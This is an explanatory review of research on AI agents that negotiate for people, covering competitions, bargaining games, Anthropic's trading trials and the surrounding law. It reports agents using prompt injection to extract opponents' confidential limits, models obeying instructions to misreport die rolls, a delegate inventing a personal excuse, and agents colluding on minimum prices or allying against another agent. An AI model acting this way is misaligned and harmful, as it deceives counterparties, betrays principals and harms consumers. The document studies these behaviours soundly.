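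### One model, hundreds of prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran an international competition with 278 entrants, nearly a third of whom had considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Each entrant wrote a prompt for an AI agent that had to work for either side of any negotiation. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants then saw their results and could revise their prompts. In the next round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

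All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which the organisers instructed to forget anything it knew about negotiation and follow the entrant's advice. Since the agents also faced the same opponents, differences between their average results came from the entrants' prompts. In the rental negotiations, the share of talks that ended in a deal ranged from 39% to 87% across agents, and average scores ranged from 1,378 to 2,460 points.

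The organisers judged agents on what they gained, what both sides gained together, how few messages they needed and what impression they left. They measured the impression by having the opposing model fill in a questionnaire designed for human negotiators.

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked at two traits that matter when people negotiate: warmth, which means being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance, which means being firm and pressing one's own interests. An agent can have both. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised each trait. One of the researchers independently scored a random fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed well.

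The table shows how much more or less an agent gained, on average, if its prompt scored 50 points higher on one trait. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, completed deals | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | unclear | unclear |
| Used chair | +$3 | unclear | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | unclear | +28 points |
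| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | unclear | unclear |

For comparison, the average agent gained $37 on the table, $28 on the chair, 1,634 points on the job and 1,900 on the rental.

Warm agents usually gave up something in each deal but gained overall because they made more deals. Between 25% and 37% of the talks failed, depending on the task. In the rental task, the two sides together got 1,000 points if talks failed and about 5,500 if they reached a deal. A prompt that scored 50 points higher on warmth raised the average combined total by about 520 points. Completed deals were worth no more with warmer prompts, so the whole increase must come from the deal rate, which would have to rise by about 12 percentage points.

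Dominance had no clear effect on whether the talks succeeded, so agents could be firm without driving the other side away. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives two examples. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and its opponents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It reached deals, gained a lot and left a good impression.

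These are correlations, and entrants who wrote warm prompts may also have written better prompts in other ways. The two traits together explain at most 1% of the variation in agents' gains across negotiations. The advantage of warmth also depends on how often talks fail. If impasse is as rare as in Liang and Xu's tests, a warm agent has few deals to save but may still make concessions in every negotiation. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, similarly cautions that a side with very poor alternatives may keep talking however coldly the other side behaves.

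Although warm agents had earned more in the preliminary round and dominant agents had not, the average prompt among the 157 people who entered both rounds became less warm and more dominant after the feedback. The theory of strategic delegation also predicts a drift towards tough delegates, but in the theory each principal gains by choosing a tougher one. In the final, dominance clearly raised an agent's overall gain only in the chair negotiation.

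### Tricking the other model

Some entrants tried to make the opposing model reveal confidential information through prompt injection, which means sending messages that the model treats as instructions. One of their agents was among the best at claiming value. It found out what the other side was prepared to offer and then held out for it. A person would probably recognise a request for confidential information as inappropriate and refuse.

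This agent did not win, because the organisers counted the impressions agents left on their opponents and it ranked in the bottom 12% on that measure. Someone selling a bicycle to a stranger has less reason to care about the impression their agent leaves. Both sides also ran on the same model, so a delegate that guards secrets badly can lose most of the surplus to one that is no more capable.

Principals could protect themselves by telling their delegates less. If Ann would pay up to $200 for Ben's bicycle but gives her delegate a limit of $170, a trick can reveal only the $170. But she misses every deal between $170 and $200. Principals could also write prompts that are harder to exploit. The prompt that scored highest in the contract negotiations told its agent to analyse both sides' priorities in advance and to keep that analysis from the other side. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test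 attacks and defences systematically, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the competition cannot show how well newer models would resist such tricks.

### Who wrote the instructions

If millions of people used the same few models, their negotiations might turn out more alike. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) with the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000.

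Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would bargain over a car with other participants' agents, once as buyer and once as seller. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Everyone had the same goal, because the bonus depended only on the surplus their agents won, at $1 for every $1,000 averaged over the two roles. For comparison, people also negotiated over the same car directly with each other, exchanging offers in real time.

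Results varied at least as much between agents as between people. Some variation is inevitable, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. To separate chance from the effect of the instructions, Imas, Lee and Misra matched each agent with many different counterparts. Suppose Ann's agent sells the car for about $21,000 to one buyer's agent after another, while Ben's gets about $19,000 from the same buyers. Luck or an easy opponent can't explain such a steady gap, so it must come from what Ann and Ben wrote. The experiment found such steady differences. According to *Agentic Interactions*, who designed an agent mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more.

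Prompt writers' characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, although the agents had no information about them. Some of these characteristics had the opposite effect when people bargained directly. The text of the prompts, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the conversion produces far more variables than a questionnaire does. But they suggest that much of what makes a prompt effective cannot be predicted from who wrote it.

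Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. Better models made little difference in their experiment, so giving everybody the same good model would not necessarily close the gap. Sharing good prompts might help more. A charity could, for example, write one for car buyers and copy it at no cost. Such a prompt would help less with wishes that only the principal can describe. The effect of instructions may vary with the setting. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded real goods for 69 employees, aggressive instructions made no detectable difference.

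### Similar totals, different conduct

A delegate can also match a person's results while behaving quite differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then had AI agents play the same games from the same starting positions.

Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everybody. The value of every other colour differs from player to player, anywhere from $0.10 to $1.00, and only the player knows it. Players take turns to offer a swap, which the other two can accept or decline, and the game ends after nine offers. Suppose Ann values a blue chip at $0.20 and Ben values it at $0.90. Ben could make her any of these offers:

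| Ben's offer | Ben's gain | Ann's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 green chips for 6 blue | $0.40 | $3.80 |
| 10 green chips for 10 blue | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 green chips for 10 blue | $6.50 | $0.50 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to make generous offers like the one in the top row. They sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and often proposed swaps that would leave them worse off. People tended to propose trading equal numbers of chips. The Bayesian agents, programs written for this game, made offers like the one in the bottom row. They use the swaps that other players accept or refuse to estimate how much those players value each colour, then make the offer with the highest expected gain.

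With three colours of chip, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%, depending on the number of colours, and the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%. The Bayesian agents' offers often failed, but they still did best, partly because they accept any swap that leaves them better off. A Bayesian agent in Ann's place would accept a gain of $0.50 while Ben took $6.50, a swap that a person might refuse on principle.

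Qian and colleagues interpret the even swaps as a sign that people care about fairness. Players could not see each other's values, so trading equal numbers of chips was the only kind of fairness everyone could see. But trading equal numbers was also an easy rule to follow, and players who described their strategies mentioned profit about twice as often as cooperation. None of the strategies they described was associated with higher gains.

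GPT-4o's generosity did not lower the group's total much, since what one agent gave away another received. But it did cause agents to give up chips early that they needed for better swaps later. A principal would have more reason to worry, because a delegate that habitually makes Ben's first offer gives most of the surplus to the other side. Qian and colleagues did not measure how much a generous model would lose to a tougher opponent, since they never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in one group.

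Both language models date from 2024. A newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not reliably propose valid swaps in this study, but it outperformed human players in later work on the same game that used more elaborate prompting. Prompting can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

### Adviser, coach or delegate

The later study, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), had 243 people play the chip game in 81 groups of three. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an adviser that suggested a move, a coach that commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate that made the move for the player. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on every turn players could use the help or act alone.

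After playing, 44% of the players said they would choose the adviser for another game, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Many who preferred the adviser said it was effective and left them in control. But the delegate produced the largest gains. Groups without AI earned an average of $5.37 for every $10 they could have earned through the best possible swaps. The average rose to $5.43 with an adviser, $5.63 with a coach and $6.21 with a delegate.

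The evidence for the delegate's advantage is suggestive. Taken alone, a difference as large as the one between $5.37 and $6.21 would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after Zhu and colleagues adjusted for the three comparisons they made. The gain per player was even less certain.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the fact that players could not edit its offers. Offers generated by the AI created more total value than the players' own offers in all three conditions. But players with an adviser sent its suggested offer unchanged only 71% of the time, and their changes made the swaps more like those people propose unaided.

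Delegates also seem to have helped people who didn't use them. In the $10 game, players would earn $1.79 each without AI. When delegates were available, players who used one for at least one offer earned $2.01, and those who never did earned $2.18. The delegates proposed larger swaps that were especially good for whoever accepted them, so nearly half the total benefit went to non-users. This result is contrary to the fear that delegates will exploit people without one. However, it gives each player a reason to let the others delegate, and a principal might prefer a less generous delegate.

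These comparisons are also uncertain because players chose whether to use the delegate, so those who declined may have been better traders to begin with. The non-users' gain over players without AI could also be due to chance. Randomly assigning delegates to some members of each group would give a clearer answer.

### Asking a delegate to cheat

Delegation may also affect how honest people are, because a principal can profit from a lie without telling it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a die roll in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so anyone who rolled a 2 could earn four extra cents by reporting a 6.

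In the first experiment, which had 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

- When participants had to state which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75% were honest.
- When they chose example data to train the machine, about 50% were.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were.

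A second experiment let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Changing the labels on the dial did not change the result.

Most people would instruct a delegate in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

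Many of the human agents instructed to cheat fully refused and reported the true rolls, although they would have earned more by complying. By contrast, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Warnings made the models comply less often, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed after the principal's instructions. But whoever writes such a ban has to specify the lie in advance, which is hard to do for an open-ended negotiation. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but that isn't guaranteed, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the most responsive to warnings.

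The lies in these studies took money from a research budget, and people may behave differently when a lie would hurt a neighbour. Still, the results suggest that the design of a delegate's controls matters. A negotiating app with a slider from "fair" to "best price" would resemble the dial, while one with a text box would resemble the third study. A human agent may also refuse when a house seller asks them to deny that the roof leaks, and a delegate that simply obeys would remove that check.

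### From pairs of delegates to a population

Vaccaro and colleagues' competition comes closest to a population of delegates, since every agent met every other one. But an agent's score depends on its opponents, as in the ANAC tournaments. In the rental task, for example, an agent with 50 extra points of warmth gave up about 90 points in each deal, and nearly all of them went to the other side. If every agent became equally warm, these transfers would cancel out, and everyone would benefit from the extra deals. But a ruthless agent might then do well, because few of the others would walk away. The competition had only two rounds, with different tasks, so we cannot tell from it what mix of warm and ruthless agents people would eventually settle on.

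Each experiment also isolates one source of inequality. Liang and Xu point out that Imas and colleagues varied the person, Vaccaro and colleagues varied the prompt, and their own tests varied the company that supplied the model. Nobody has varied all three together. If people who write good prompts also buy the best models, their advantages could add up. A strong model might instead make up for a poor prompt. The gap between principals could also be wider among the general public than among the competition's entrants, only 4% of whom said they had no experience with AI.

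In the bargaining experiments, the researchers again set everyone's goals, so nobody had to explain what they themselves wanted. Someone selling a family car might accept less from a buyer who would look after it, but these experiments did not test whether the seller could get a delegate to act on that wish.

Nobody's reputation was at stake either, and no deal needed the consent of more than two parties. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a bar that needs agreement from ten neighbours.

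## Trials with real goods and negotiators in commercial use

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run two trials in which its employees traded their own belongings through delegates, so the delegates first had to find out what their principals wanted. In the experiments described above, no one took home what a delegate had bought or had to explain their tastes to one.

### A week of trading in one office

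In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office for Project Deal. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for each delegate and gave each delegate $100 to spend. The delegates then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on the office's Slack. They could not consult the people they represented, even about a final price. Afterwards, the employees brought in the goods they had sold, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and handed them over.

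The delegates listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three other markets at the same time with the same people and goods, and didn't tell participants which market was real until they had filled in a survey. In the real market and one of the others, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Many people therefore had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, which let Anthropic compare results for the same person and often for the same object.

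Opus sold one seller's broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for another seller's lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid against each other. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and settled for $35.

The table shows the average effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

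| | Difference with Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 38% |

The $2.68 gain is better compared with the average price of $20.05 than with the median of $12, because a few expensive items can raise an average difference. By that measure, the better model was worth about 13% of the price to a seller, rather than the 22% the median would give, and 12% to a buyer. Each person took part in between five and six deals per market, half of them as a seller on average, so having Opus was worth roughly $15 per person, plus whatever the extra deals brought.

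Almost all of the price gain came at the other party's expense. An Opus seller raises the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowers it by $2.45, so if everybody upgraded from Haiku, the average price would change by only 23 cents. Some of the extra deals may also have been taken from other delegates, because a snowboard that one delegate buys is no longer available to another. The real market had no Haiku delegates and produced 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. Two of those three included Haiku, so there is no sign that weaker delegates reduced total trade.

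The price estimates cover only deals that went through, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The principal would still benefit, but less of the gain would come from haggling. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two groups of deals involved different goods.

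### What participants noticed

Being represented by Haiku cost people money, but participants rated its deals and Opus's as equally fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

Somebody who sells a broken bicycle for $38 ordinarily wouldn't find out that another delegate would have got $65. But participants saw the results of all four markets when they filled in the survey, and they ranked the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who'd had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

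Anthropic concludes that people with weaker delegates might not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to show it. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Even if 60% of such people preferred Opus, a survey of 28 would find 20 or more who did only about 15% of the time. Some participants may also have noticed the difference but not cared, since getting a book they wanted can matter more than saving $2.

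Participants could also choose a bargaining style. One wanted coworkers to think of them as nice and "not a haggler", and another told Claude to open with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, and as buyers they paid 56 cents more, but both differences could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could also be chance.

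Instructions may still matter more than these results suggest. An asking price is an instruction, and sellers who named a high one may have earned more because of it, or may have owned better things. The results are also too imprecise to rule out anything from an 8-point drop in the chance of a sale to an 18-point rise, a range that includes the estimated advantage of Opus over Haiku. Imas and colleagues, who found large effects from instructions, let people practise and rewrite their prompts, while participants in Project Deal had only one short interview.

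The interviews also left things out. One delegate judged its principal's taste well but didn't know what he owned, and bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another delegate, negotiating a free day out with a colleague's dog, made up an excuse for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online. The outing still went ahead, but an invented detail about something like a bicycle's brakes would be more serious.

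The participants were all volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the delegates, and would see each other at the office afterwards. The company says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but Anthropic employees are probably keener on the idea than most people.

### What a delegate learns in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel. The Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that it involved 201 employees in six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent a delegate to trade for something they would enjoy.

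The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their delegate's. The person and the delegate agreed on which book was better in 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is still a weak basis for committing somebody to a deal. Given two books picked at random from the list, the delegate would choose the one its principal liked less 39% of the time. Some of those mistakes hardly matter, because a person may like their fourth and fifth choices almost equally.

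The delegates traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to their lack of information about the participants. Suppose Ann tells Claude that she has been reading detective novels but not that she is tired of them. Her delegate would turn down a biography she would have loved and get her the best detective novel on offer, as would a more skilful negotiator with the same information.

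The best models captured nearly all the surplus in Liang and Xu's tests, but they were given their principals' interests as numbers. When a delegate has to learn those interests from a person, much of the value can be lost before the bargaining starts. Books are also an easy case, since most people can talk about their reading and a bad choice wastes only a few evenings. Someone who has never lived above a bar may not know how much they value a quiet night, so a longer interview would not necessarily help.

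Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander reports that half of the delegates had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help make sure that everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless delegates scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and upgrading from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. If the scale ran evenly from a person's least favourite of ten books to their favourite, 0.02 would be about a fifth of a place in the ranking, and the upgrade about one place.

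In both trials, the model mattered more than the bargaining style. But Anthropic compared its cheapest model with a much stronger one. Two strong models might differ less, and a carefully written prompt might have more effect than an instruction to be ruthless. Anthropic also sells the more expensive model, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the comparison.

### Accepting a worse book for somebody else's sake

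Some of the cooperative delegates accepted books that ranked lower for their principals so that everyone would get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Whether the delegates acted faithfully depends on what their principals wanted. If Ann would have taken the worse book herself to help a colleague, a delegate that does so represents her well. Many people would do that at an office book swap, especially one meant to find everyone a summer read they would enjoy. But the instruction to look after everybody came from Anthropic, and under the duty of loyalty in agency law, the principal decides whether to be generous. A lawyer who gave up part of a client's settlement because the other side seemed poor would break that duty unless the client had agreed.

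A selfish person might also prefer a market in which every delegate gives way a little, because it protects them from getting nothing and they seem to lose little by it. But people with ruthless delegates get the same protection without giving anything up, so each person still has a reason to send one. A company that supplies all the delegates could solve this by making them all cooperative, much as a mediator in Madmon and Tennenholtz's proposal would restrict the choice of agents.

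That solution gives the supplier a lot of influence. If Claude represents both Ann and Ben, Anthropic has two customers to keep happy, and neither can easily tell whether a concession reflects their own wishes or the company's. The delegate could at least report the concession. A message such as "I took your sixth choice so that Ben would get a book" would let Ann object before the next trade.

### Software that already bargains

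Most negotiating software in commercial use represents a company dealing with a person. Since 2021, Walmart has used a chatbot from Pactum, which sells automated negotiation, to agree on discounts and payment terms with smaller suppliers. Walmart's buyers had little time for these contracts, so many suppliers kept their old terms. This fits Shahidi and colleagues' prediction that delegates will attempt deals nobody would otherwise have bothered with. But the supplier is typically a person typing into a chat window, so Walmart's experience is weak evidence about how two delegates would bargain with each other. Published figures on savings also come largely from the companies involved.

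People can exploit software as well. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded another AI agent to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. Customers in both shops were trying to trick the agent, whereas Project Deal's delegates had no instructions to trick anyone. Models have improved since the first of these trials, but a delegate that deals with strangers will still meet people and other delegates that try to trick it.

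Some services now act for the buyer. In *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) interviewed Zach Shefska, chief executive of CarEdge, which sells automated negotiation to car buyers. Shefska argues that dealers have more experience because they sell cars every day while most people buy one only occasionally, and that an agent can narrow this gap by collecting written quotes, comparing fees and spotting differences between advertised and actual prices. Much of that benefit would come from comparing dealers, which requires more patience than bargaining skill. Shefska has a commercial interest in the argument and gives no figures on how much buyers save.

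Other products bring several people's agents together without formal negotiation. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add food to one group order, and an OpenAI product that gives each member of a team an agent in a shared workspace. Such agents still have to divide a budget or choose a restaurant, so they face small versions of the same conflicts.

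AI can also change a negotiation just by giving advice. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers say that clients who use AI have unrealistic expectations about their claims, bring up inaccurate or irrelevant cases and second-guess their lawyers more often, and that this makes cases harder to settle. Suppose a claimant would reasonably accept $50,000 and the other side would pay up to $60,000. If a chatbot convinces the claimant that the case is worth $90,000, no deal is possible. A delegate instructed by this claimant would start with the same mistaken minimum, and might hold to it longer than a lawyer who could explain the error. The lawyers are not neutral, though, because clients who question their advice make their work harder.

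### What Anthropic asked the law firms

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) describes the aim as defending a client without crushing the other side. Possible uses include haggling over goods, customer service disputes and salary offers. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

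Lawyers' own rules are less gentle than that aim suggests. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but the official commentary says that a statement about what a client would settle for ordinarily doesn't count as one. A lawyer may therefore say that a client won't take less than $100,000 when the client would take $80,000, but may not say that a roof is sound when the lawyer knows it leaks. The client, not the lawyer, decides whether to accept a settlement, and none of these rules requires the lawyer to make sure the other side does well.

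A delegate that followed these rules would bluff about its reservation value and tell the truth about the goods. If Anthropic also wants its delegates to bargain less hard for the other side's sake, it will need a reason from outside lawyers' ethics. Human lawyers often bargain less hard than they could, partly because they will meet the same opponents again. A delegate that bargains once with a stranger doesn't have that reason, unless its conduct could affect its supplier's reputation.

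The delegates in Project Deal never checked with their principals, and Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world. A question about the snowboard would have prevented the duplicate purchase. But if Ann receives forty questions about a $12 lamp, she will probably start approving everything without reading it. Schelling's argument also implies that checking in weakens a delegate's threats.

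Another question, Colliander reports, is how to make a delegate suspicious enough of other agents without making it "paranoid". A delegate that believes everything may end up like the shopkeeper that gave away its stock, but if it believed nothing, it would treat the bar owner's news about the baby upstairs as a bargaining trick. The delegate could check claims that affect the price, such as a rival offer, and pass on information that might change what its principal wants.

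In their report on Project Swap, Anthropic's researchers compare delegates with human professionals. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and financial advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The ten-book ranking is a simple version of such a test. Before signing anything, the delegate could predict its principal's choices in ten concrete cases and let the principal correct the mistakes.

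### Whether a business may refuse to deal with a delegate

A delegate is of little use if the other side will not deal with it. The first major court case on this concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can shop and place orders on Amazon for its user. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) reports that Amazon sued, arguing that the agent had entered its store without authorisation while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the agent. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the block because the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The court declined to rehear the matter in September, and the underlying case continues.

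The ruling helps people who want to bring their own agent, but it concerns access, not bargaining, and Comet was buying at Amazon's listed prices. A shop that has to admit a customer's agent can still refuse to haggle with it, just as it can with the customer. The court's reasoning also applies better to an agent that carries out a single order than to a delegate that decides, over several weeks, when to buy and at what price.

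Shefska doesn't think the law should make every business negotiate with every agent, and he accepts that a dealer may check whether an agent has its customer's permission. But he argues that a dealer who would give a person a written price should have a compelling operational or security reason to refuse the same price to that person's agent. He expects dealers to welcome agents anyway, because an agent represents a serious buyer and saves the sales staff hours of preliminary questions.

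That prediction is more convincing for some dealers than for others. Dealers with low prices gain when buyers can compare easily, but those that earn most of their profit from customers who don't compare have good reason to keep agents out, at least until too many customers use them.

A business could also accept delegates but charge the people they represent a different price. Manchon describes a test from December 2025 in which Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said the price tests were limited and random and used no personal data, and it ended them within two weeks. A seller with the same technology could quote higher prices to buyers whose delegates bargain badly, or lower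 prices to those whose delegates compare all the local shops.

Sellers would find this easier if agents identified themselves. Shefska cites the Personal Agent Protocol, a planned standard from Sierra and Meta that would let businesses recognise authorised agents. He also cites Walmart's work on letting approved shopping agents use its inventory. Identification would help a shop stop fraud and confirm that an agent has permission to buy. But if the shop decides which agents to approve, it can turn away the toughest bargainers, leaving customers with agents much like those that Shahidi and colleagues compare to rented bowling shoes.

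### Who has to honour the deal

Anthropic wrote in April 2026, when it published Project Deal, that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". Few laws deal specifically with language models as delegates, but under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The law treats the software as a tool, so the contract generally binds the people or companies that used it.

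Different rules apply to human agents. If a broker sells a painting for less than the owner authorised, the owner can sometimes cancel the sale, depending on whether the buyer had good reason to think the broker had permission. The broker may then have to compensate whoever lost money. Software has no money, so the principal, the other side or the supplier has to bear the loss.

Suppose a neighbour tells a delegate to accept no less than $20 from a bar for a noisy night, and it agrees to $15. If the deal binds the neighbour, the neighbour has to seek compensation from the delegate's supplier, whose terms of service may exclude it. If it doesn't, the bar may lose money because it has already hired a band. The supplier is in the best position to prevent such errors, which is a reason to make it pay for them. But it can't tell whether the neighbour said $20 unless somebody has kept a record.

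According to Colliander, the signed document that Anthropic has considered would confirm the delegate's task and the rules it has to follow, much like a power of attorney. It would help in a dispute between the neighbour and the supplier. It would do less to protect the bar, which needs to know before it hires the band that $15 is within the delegate's authority. Showing the bar the document would confirm this but would also reveal the neighbour's reservation value. Separate software could instead check only the final price and answer yes or no. It would have to limit the number of checks, because a bar that could test one price after another would soon find the minimum.

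Mistakes are another difficulty. In 2017, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left its market with almost no orders, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to do so. People can sometimes undo a contract if the other side knew they were making a serious mistake. Programs had made the trades on both sides and could not have such knowledge, so the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known. It found no sign that he had meant to take advantage of another's mistake.

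That approach is harder to apply to a language model. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price the program would use when market data ran out. Nobody chooses the individual offers a language model makes, so there may be no person whose knowledge a court can examine. If Ann's delegate realises that Ben's delegate has misplaced a decimal point in an offer, and quickly accepts it, a court would have to decide whether to treat the delegate's knowledge as Ann's.

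Companies have had little success in blaming their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning could make Ben liable if his delegate invented a recent brake repair. A large company can afford such costs, but someone selling a single bicycle may not be able to.

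Contract law also works best when a harm comes from a particular deal. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether people harmed by the combined dealings of many agents could reach anyone with the authority to put things right. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, but expects nobody to be able to settle disputes between platforms. If thousands of landlords' and tenants' delegates bargained separately and rents rose across a city, a tenant might have no broken contract to complain about and no single person to blame.

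## Collusion and other failures in markets of many agents

If rents rise across a city after thousands of delegates have bargained, the cause may be collusion. The landlords' delegates might agree on a minimum rent. A landlord's delegate and a tenant's delegate might agree on terms that suit the company that supplies them both but suit neither principal. Or, without any agreement, each landlord's delegate might keep its rent high because it expects the others to do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion and have studied it closely because competition law usually targets explicit agreements.

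### Alliances between agents

Language models readily agree on prices when they can talk in private. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets where three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

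Agents can also ally against another agent. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three agents queued for one computer. Each needed it for six hours and later for another four, but only the first 20 hours were cheap enough to afford. An agent that had just finished a turn could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, the first agent used this power, each time to move the third agent ahead of the second. When moving an agent was free, the first and third tended to take turns until both had finished, and the second could not complete its job. When each move cost $80, the alliance broke up sooner.

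The alliance also got two jobs finished, at the second agent's expense. In the original order, each of the three agents would have completed its six hours, leaving two cheap hours, and none could have afforded the remaining four hours of its job. Similarly, in a street where a majority can approve late music, the bar's delegate could win over six neighbours by promising to point the speakers at the other four.

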